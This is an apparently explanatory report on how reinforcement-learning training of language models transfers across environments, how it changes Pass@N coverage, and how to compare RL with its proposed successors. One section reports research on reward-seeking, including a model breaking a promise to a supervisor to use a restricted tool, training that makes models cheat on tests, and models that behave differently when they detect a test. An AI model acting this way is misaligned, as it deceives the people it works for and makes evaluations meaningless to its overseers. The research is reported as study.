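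Unlike with AdA, outsiders don't know which tasks the commercial models were trained on. Epoch suspected in July that focused training would raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games. The same could be true of ARC-AGI-3. Keeping its test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but the developer can still train the model on thousands of similar puzzles. Astra's score on an obscure card game jumped at the same time, which makes it less likely that training on such puzzles explains the whole improvement. A stronger check would use a new type of game, built after the model's training had ended, and score the model with and without practice.

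## Testing whether training on one kind of task helps with others

A developer who trains a model on thousands of puzzles may want to know whether it has also become better at other work, such as finding products in an online shop. One way to find out is to build a transfer matrix. The tester trains a separate copy of the model in each of several environments and tests every copy in all of them. If S(i, j) is the score in environment j after training in environment i, and B(j) is the base model's score in environment j, each cell of the matrix is

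T(i, j) = S(i, j) − B(j).

Cells with i = j give held-in gains, and the rest give held-out gains. Five environments yield 5 held-in cells and 20 held-out ones.

### Five environments, two models

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) built this matrix for two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights (3B and 7B). They used five text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers factual questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it plays a game about crafting items. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid and handles objects. Each score averages eight attempts at every test task.

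The first row of the table gives the 7B model's scores before training. The other rows give the change after training in one environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
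| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Training helped far more on the kinds of task it covered than on others. The average gain was 41.5 points on held-in tasks and 3.4 points on held-out tasks. For the 3B model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3.

### What the averages hide

Most of the 7B model's held-out gain comes from BabyAI. Training in other environments raised the BabyAI score by an average of 10.6 points, while the other 16 held-out scores rose by an average of 1.7. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills carry over easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because they require little background knowledge. SearchQA and ALFWorld gained nothing on average from training elsewhere. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens.", so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about how to correct them. The same training would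 have produced a much higher average gain if more of the test environments had been like BabyAI.

Transfer can also be lopsided. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, but training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1. In one WebShop task that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item. The agent trained on ALFWorld struggled with SearchQA, which requires refining failed queries, and repeated nearly the same search until it ran out of turns.

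The worst result came from training on BabyAI and testing on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues say the agent came to depend on that list and then had trouble choosing valid actions without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

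The direction of the effect differs between the two models in 6 of the 20 held-out cells. The cause could be model size or chance variation between training runs, which averaging eight attempts doesn't remove.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Skills carried over much better within an environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. They trained on one half and tested on both. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks.

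| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop and ALFWorld, training on easy tasks gave the model more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how the environment works, which the model can do just as well on easy tasks. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the 3B model's turns per task from 10.8 to 4.2, which fits this explanation. Less of the improvement carried over in SearchQA, where each hard question may need a fact or a search that no easy question does.

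Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order produced the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so it is a reasonable default but not always the best choice.

### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The agents forgot little of what they had learned in the first environment, where their scores fell by 2.0 points on average. The largest loss was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after further training on SearchQA.

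Training in the first environment rarely helped the agent in the second, though. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent scored lower in the second environment than one trained only there, and the average difference was −2.3 points. Xi and colleagues describe the results in the second environment as equal to or better than those from training there alone, but this is true of only some pairs. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for one trained only there.

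Skills that an agent had practised directly lasted better than skills it had gained by transfer. Adding BabyAI training barely changed the WebShop score of an agent that had trained in WebShop (86.5 before and 86.4 after), but it cut the WebShop score of an agent that had trained in TextCraft instead from 38.3 to 23.0.

The effects in the matrix also can't be added together to predict the result of training in two environments in turn. The model started with a BabyAI score of 67.0. Training in ALFWorld alone raised it to 72.9 and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order matters too. The model scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA than after training in the reverse order.

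Training in two environments improved performance in an unfamiliar environment only slightly more than training in one. The 20 agents trained in two environments gained an average of 3.8 points across the three environments that each had not trained in, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment.

Xi and colleagues also trained on all five environments, either in sequence or mixed at random. The two methods gave similar final scores, although long sequences caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. These runs can't show whether a mixture helps in new environments, because all five were used in training. To measure that, an experimenter would train on four environments, test on the fifth, and repeat until each environment had been left out once.

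### The same mathematics, two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same training to two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained each model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates, using 16 responses to each of 512 problems per update. They then tested both models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table gives eight of the results, in per cent.

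| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
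| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Both improved on two and got worse on four, including both safety tests. The average change across the 14 was +3.4 points for Qwen and +0.9 for Gemma, but without CoQA the averages fall to +0.5 and −1.1.

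The Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model, which had only been pretrained. A base model can gain a lot just by learning to give a clean answer and stop, which may explain part of Qwen's jump from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA. Gemma also learned less from the training itself, gaining 2 to 4 points on three of the four mathematics benchmarks and slipping slightly on the fourth, while Qwen gained 6 to 19 points on all four. Researchers would have to train a base and an instruction-tuned version of the same model to separate the effect of the model family from that of the starting point.

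A model's score can fall even when it still has the ability being tested. In one ToolUse task, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls from a lookup tool. Before training, it made the correct call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, but then wrote an imaginary continuation of the exchange and called the tool again, so the grader marked it wrong. Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes to a shift in which strategies the model tends to use.

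Changing the training data helped with some of these losses but not others. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its score on CodeContests rose to 30.2%. Its AIME score rose even more, to 46.2%, but its scores on ToolUse and IFEval fell further.

### Does imitation memorise?

These losses seem to contradict a popular view that reinforcement learning generalises while imitation memorises. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them with the rules or appearance changed. For example, a model that had learned the card game with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10 had to play with them worth 11, 12 and 13. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Does Math Reasoning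 Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues extended the comparison to other subjects and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred more broadly than SFT and did less damage to other skills.

Cheng and colleagues took their mathematics problems from Huan's study and also ran the SFT comparison, using 40,000 worked solutions by a larger Qwen model. SFT was better for learning mathematics, taking Qwen to 63.0% on AIME 2024, nearly twice the score from reinforcement learning. But it made Qwen worse on 10 of the 14 other benchmarks and Gemma worse on all 14, often by a lot. Reinforcement learning also made Gemma worse on 10, though most of those losses were under five points.

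Some features of this comparison exaggerate the damage from SFT. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning. Gemma was also trained to imitate a model from another family, whereas Qwen imitated one from its own family. Some of the lowest scores are also poor measures of knowledge. After SFT, Qwen scored exactly 0% on one science benchmark, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42% to 56%, higher than after reinforcement learning. Qwen probably scored zero because it no longer answered in the required form or within the length limit.

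Fu and Liu (2026) found a milder result with a narrower test in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They tested models on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has learned "jump twice" and "turn left" in separate commands might have to carry out "jump twice and turn left". The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on four of these tests, after SFT alone and after SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward.

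| Test | SFT | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands than in training | 11.9% | 18.5% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| COGS, translating sentences into logic | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| CFQ, translating questions into database queries | 81.1% | 83.1% |

Reinforcement learning helped every time, but usually by only two or three points. A model that gets 81% of new combinations right after SFT has clearly done more than memorise. But Fu and Liu found that its mistakes often reproduced structures that were common in training, so the slogan describes its errors better than its overall performance. They had to begin with SFT because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable.

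### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer an explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). They found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's responses on the new task from what it would have written before. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends towards the ones closest to the original model. SFT moves the model towards the responses in its training examples, however far those are from what the model would have written.

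Suppose a model solves a certain problem by algebra 30% of the time and by drawing up a table 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods. In an idealised case it raises both in proportion, until the model uses algebra 97% of the time and a table 3%. Imitating a teacher who always draws tables would instead bring tables to 100%. Both models now always succeed, but they have moved by different amounts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

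KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability),

taken over the new model's responses. It is ln(1/0.31) ≈ 1.2 for the first model and ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for the second.

The explanation depends on the model learning from responses it wrote itself, which *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) also identifies as a major factor. The explanation fits the results for Gemma, which lost more than Qwen when both imitated a Qwen model. But a small change to the model can still be harmful. Reinforcement learning produced the imaginary exchanges that spoiled Qwen's tool calls, and no measure of how far the model had moved on mathematics problems would have revealed which other tasks would suffer.

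### What reconciles the findings

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Chu, Huan and their colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT, while the losses in the transfer matrix and in the Gemma results are measured against the model before training. A method can cause less forgetting than SFT and still leave a model worse at programming contests than it was before training.

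Transfer also depended on how similar the test tasks were to the training tasks. Skills carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment, fairly well to the same game with changed rules, and unreliably to environments with different actions and feedback. Large gains in other environments were most likely when training happened to fix the reason the model had been failing, such as clumsy searching or untidy answers. When a model had already learned good habits, there was more that training could disrupt.

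A claim that reinforcement learning "transfers" needs to specify the starting model, the training tasks, the test tasks and the comparison. Without these details, the evidence supports predictions as different as a 42-point gain (Qwen on CoQA) and an 18-point loss (the 7B model in WebShop after training on BabyAI).

### From small models to frontier training

All these experiments used open models with at most 14 billion weights, and the agents in the transfer matrix trained in no more than five environments. Lambert estimates that current large-scale training of agents uses about one million. The number of environments could matter a great deal, as the number of training levels did in CoinRun. An agent that trains in many environments can't rely on a list of available actions if most of those environments don't provide one.

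However, a new CoinRun level comes from the same generator as the old ones, whereas a new workplace may resemble nothing in the training set. Going from one environment to two added only 0.4 points to the average held-out gain, though two environments are too few to predict the effect of a million. Individual cells in the matrix are even less useful as forecasts. The 3B model's matrix gets the direction wrong for the 7B model in 6 of 20 cases, so it can't be used to predict much about a model hundreds of times larger.

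The small experiments are more useful for showing what to check. Narrow training can damage instruction-following and refusals without lowering the score the developer is watching, and training on a mixture of tasks mainly protects the skills in that mixture. A frontier developer can't fill in a matrix with a million rows, but it could leave a whole family of environments out of training, such as everything involving spreadsheets, and compare the model's progress there with its progress on the families used in training.

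### The transfer of motives

An agent can also carry an unintended aim into a new environment, even if its skills transfer perfectly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe work from 2022 on CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right. The agent had learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such effects in over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

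One such feature for a language model is the grader, the automated process that scores its responses. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that shares the developer's aims, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

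Their method is to make the two aims conflict. They write synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, about what different parties prefer. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trains on the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

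grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy) − (share in the second).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that instead follows users has a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more prominent, both copies would use more of them and the gap would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues train these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in its prompt, because the model might disbelieve a strange claim there or recognise it as a test.

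They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, later stages favoured the grader more over users and developers. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

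| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model could look very dishonest or fairly honest, depending on what it believed about the grader. If it acts honestly only when it thinks the grader values honesty, a good result on an honesty test is weak evidence about how it will behave when nobody is grading.

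The measure also responds to training that should affect it. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised the gap from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5. This agreed with the view of that model's makers that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

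The rise during o3's training may not happen in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find a similar rise. This was a course project on one model, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Whether it does may depend on the amount and variety of training.

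### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. Such measurements could test arguments that are still mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

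For example, suppose a model receives 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, while a habit that works in all of them can be reinforced up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the limit for the trick falls to 10, while the limit for the habit stays at 10,000. The argument assumes that reinforcing a habit in one environment also strengthens it in the others, which the transfer matrix suggests is far from automatic.

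Working out what the grader checks is a habit of this kind, but so are reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. More varied training tasks should therefore strengthen useful general skills along with reward-seeking, and may not help a developer separate them. Developers usually correct a bad shortcut by adding training cases in which it fails, such as levels with the coin on the left. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in the new cases too.

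This also complicates measuring transfer. A model that has learned to work out how tests are scored could improve in every column of a transfer matrix, including environments it has never seen, without improving as much on work that nobody is scoring. A tester can check for this by running the held-out tasks twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work, and comparing the gains from training.

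## Testing whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A higher score after training can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, a forecaster could estimate how far it can improve a model by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Any progress beyond that limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as better pretraining.

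### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

The usual measure of coverage is Pass@N with a large N. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, it fails N independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, so

Pass@N = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. Its Pass@1 is 5%, and its Pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. After training, it has an 80% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 has risen to 48%, but Pass@100 has fallen to 60%. The base model scores higher from 18 attempts onward. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a good answer the first time, but the base model is better for someone who can make 100 attempts and has an automatic way to recognise a correct one.

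### The crossing in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

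The table follows Qwen2.5-7B through one training run. The test used 821 competition problems from the same collection as the training problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later.

The trained model also solved few problems that the base model couldn't. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, but the trained models still fell well short of that limit. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's Pass@1 on the competition problems was more than 40 points below the base model's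 Pass@256.

Their own results include exceptions to the claim that a trained model can solve only what its base model can. One of the six algorithms, Reinforce++, finished about half a point above the base model at Pass@256 on all three problem sets. In programming, the trained model solved at least one problem that its base model had missed. These differences are small, but they are a reason to say that training usually narrows the range of problems a model can solve, not that it never widens it.

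### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@N also counts lucky guesses as successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would give a Pass@1,024 of about 64%. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, where guessing at random among four options would give a Pass@16 of about 99%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@N, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 contest took place after the base model's training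 data ended, so it couldn't have memorised those answers.

The advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks, where the base model also soon found sound solutions. There was no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so a language model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran this judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge could still favour the tidier style of a trained model. The main comparison also covers only one pair of models.

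But guessing can't fully explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is nearly impossible. For mathematics, they removed AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining ones it had answered correctly. Of six clear cases, five had at least one valid solution. The base model can therefore reach some real solutions that Pass@1 doesn't capture, but Pass@N on mathematics contests overstates how many.

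### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training runs, became the main evidence that training adds abilities. Its developers reported that prolonged training let a model solve tasks on which the base model failed even with many attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models and compared the results question by question. They gave each model 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the number of questions in each group for the second version of the 1.5-billion-weight ProRL model.

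| Solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the base model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither model | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model could solve 48 questions it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 175 that it previously could. All the other trained models in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though the largest lost very few. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that a model can no longer solve after training, since a rise in Pass@1 can hide these losses.

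The results varied between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, including a box-moving puzzle called BoxNet, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Long training can therefore widen coverage on some tasks, as ProRL's developers claimed, but it narrowed coverage across the whole set.

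### Shifting weight among strategies

Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics both added abilities and made existing ones more reliable. They sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their pass@1 scores differ slightly from the accuracy they reported in their transfer tests because they used different sampling settings for the two.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
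|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34% | 51% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16% | 30% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Gemma's results on BoxNet reverse the usual pattern. After training, it solved more of the puzzles at least once, but succeeded less often on those it could already solve.

For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions Qwen wrote before training with 16 it wrote afterwards. A language model sorted the solutions by their main strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, all 16 times. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same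 question.

That 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy the base model rarely uses could easily be absent from 16 samples. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 solutions will use it.

Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training raises the probability of strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar problems. In the limit, only the strategies with the most support from training remain, in their original proportions to one another.

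Suppose the base model uses strategy A 98.9% of the time, B 1% and C 0.1%, and training eliminates A, raising B to 91% and C to 9%. Pass@100 rises from about 10% to almost 100% on a problem that only C can solve, but falls from 100% to zero on a problem that only A can solve. Whether a benchmark shows wider or narrower coverage after training therefore depends on how many problems of each kind it contains.

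The model makes the strong assumptions that the list of strategies is fixed, that the training problems are unrelated to one another, and that training can't change the features representing each problem. The coverage result also assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid. The model shows that shifting weight among existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow coverage. But because its list of strategies is fixed, it can't show that training never creates new ones.

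Some of the differences it explains may also be due to chance. The fall on AIME 2024 came from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise on AIME 2025 also came from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. The change on BoxNet is harder to attribute to chance, because Gemma went from solving one of its puzzles in none of 1,024 attempts to solving it in 749.

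### Is the base model a ceiling?

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability. With unlimited attempts, a base model would eventually write any proof or program by chance, so a ceiling is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Sampling can show that a solution is within reach at that number, but it can't show that a solution is absent, because even zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29%.

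The ceiling argument describes many ordinary training runs well when the number of attempts is modest. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models could match trained ones when given extra attempts and various search methods. A simple formula for the number of extra attempts predicted the trained Qwen2.5-7B's Pass@N with an average error of 3.4 points. They tested budgets of only 1 to 16 attempts and limit their conclusion to the training recipe they studied. Two models with the same score may also solve different problems.

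*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear counterexample, using a different training recipe. The researchers wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the solutions couldn't be in the pretraining data. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't improve it, because every attempt failed and the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and switched to pass-or-fail once the model occasionally succeeded. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

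The base model may have had a tiny chance of solving these puzzles, but a forecaster who sampled it 128 times and treated the result as a ceiling would have predicted zero success after training. The training's success also depended on partial credit, which is easy to give for programs with many tests but much harder to give for a mathematical argument.

The training recipe also explains some of the lost coverage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) note that the model usually makes about eight attempts at each problem during training. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate per attempt, p, is 1/8, which already puts Pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't widen coverage but can make the model abandon other strategies. In one of their runs, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training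 problems raised average Pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

After ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their algorithm can learn from such problems because it penalises wrong answers even when every attempt fails. A related method that concentrates on rarely solved problems raised Pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems. On three other benchmarks it roughly matched the base model's Pass@256, avoiding the usual drop, and it improved Pass@1 on all four.

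### From reliable steps to new results

Greater reliability alone can let a model complete longer tasks. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole proof succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. If training raises the rate to 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine. Training may have added no new kind of step, but the model can now finish a proof that it could not finish in practice before. A checker for each step would narrow the gap between the two models, because the base model could then retry a failed step without restarting the proof.

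Frontier models proved new mathematical results in 2026, including some on long-standing open problems. A model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written, so these results count against any forecast that treats existing human solutions as the limit. They don't refute the idea that the base model sets a ceiling, because it might also have found the proofs with enough attempts. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since frontier systems benefit from larger-scale pretraining, software tools and extensive search as well. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give a frontier base model the same tools, checker and computing budget as its trained version, and compare which open problems each one solves.

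## Comparing reinforcement learning with its proposed successors

A paper that proposes a successor to reinforcement learning usually shows two learning curves, with the new method's curve on top. The significance of the gap depends on the resources each method had. A fair comparison gives both methods the same samples, computation, prior data and tuning effort, or at least reports the differences.

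### What to hold equal

Algorithms can rank in the opposite order when compared at equal computing time instead of equal samples. On simulated control tasks, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared PPO with SAC, which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model. PPO was less sample-efficient, but it often reached a strong score in less time because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulator at once. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their default configurations, so the result reflects common set-ups as well as the algorithms themselves.

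PPO can train faster than a planning agent in simulation but slower on a physical robot, as some invented figures show. Suppose PPO needs 40 million samples and the planning agent needs 1 million. In simulation, PPO processes 20,000 samples a second and the planning agent only 50, because it does so much computation for each one. A physical robot supplies 50 samples a second to either method.

| Where training happens | PPO | Planning agent |
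|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| One physical robot | 9.3 days | 5.6 hours |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting every relevant budget, including the time a trained policy takes to act. A policy that needs 100 milliseconds per decision can reroute network traffic every five seconds, but it can't schedule transmissions less than a millisecond apart. *FlashSAC* (2026) times all methods on the same computer and measures the simulator's time separately from the algorithm's, so a reader with a slower simulator can estimate how the totals would change.

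Prior data is harder to equalise. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compared DreamerV3 with methods that use a language model and a set of demonstrations. It ran DreamerV3 both from scratch and with the same demonstrations already in its replay buffer. Adding the demonstrations removed one unfair advantage, but the other methods still benefited from everything the language model had learned from text.

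Known physics can give a similar head start. *DiffDreamer* (2026) combines a world model with a differentiable simulator of a drone, which lets the training algorithm calculate how each command will change the flight. It beat individually tuned versions of PPO and DreamerV3 on two flying tasks, but neither used the simulator this way. It also beat a method that had the differentiable simulator but no world model, which is a more informative comparison.

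A baseline can also lose because of a bug. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studies agents that avoid forgetting old skills by rehearsing them inside a world model. An obvious alternative that takes less compute is to imitate recordings of past successes. In the first version of that baseline, the recorded actions were one step out of line with the observations, so imitating them made agents lose skills. The researchers caught the error because they had tested whether imitating a successful skill preserved it. After the fix, the baseline passed every test they had set and used less compute per update.

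### How stable are the rankings?

In a large offline study, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of combinations, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds. Most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but on continuous-control tasks the algorithms' ranking kept changing after that. If researchers tune their own method carefully and run a rival with published settings, extra seeds won't correct the bias.

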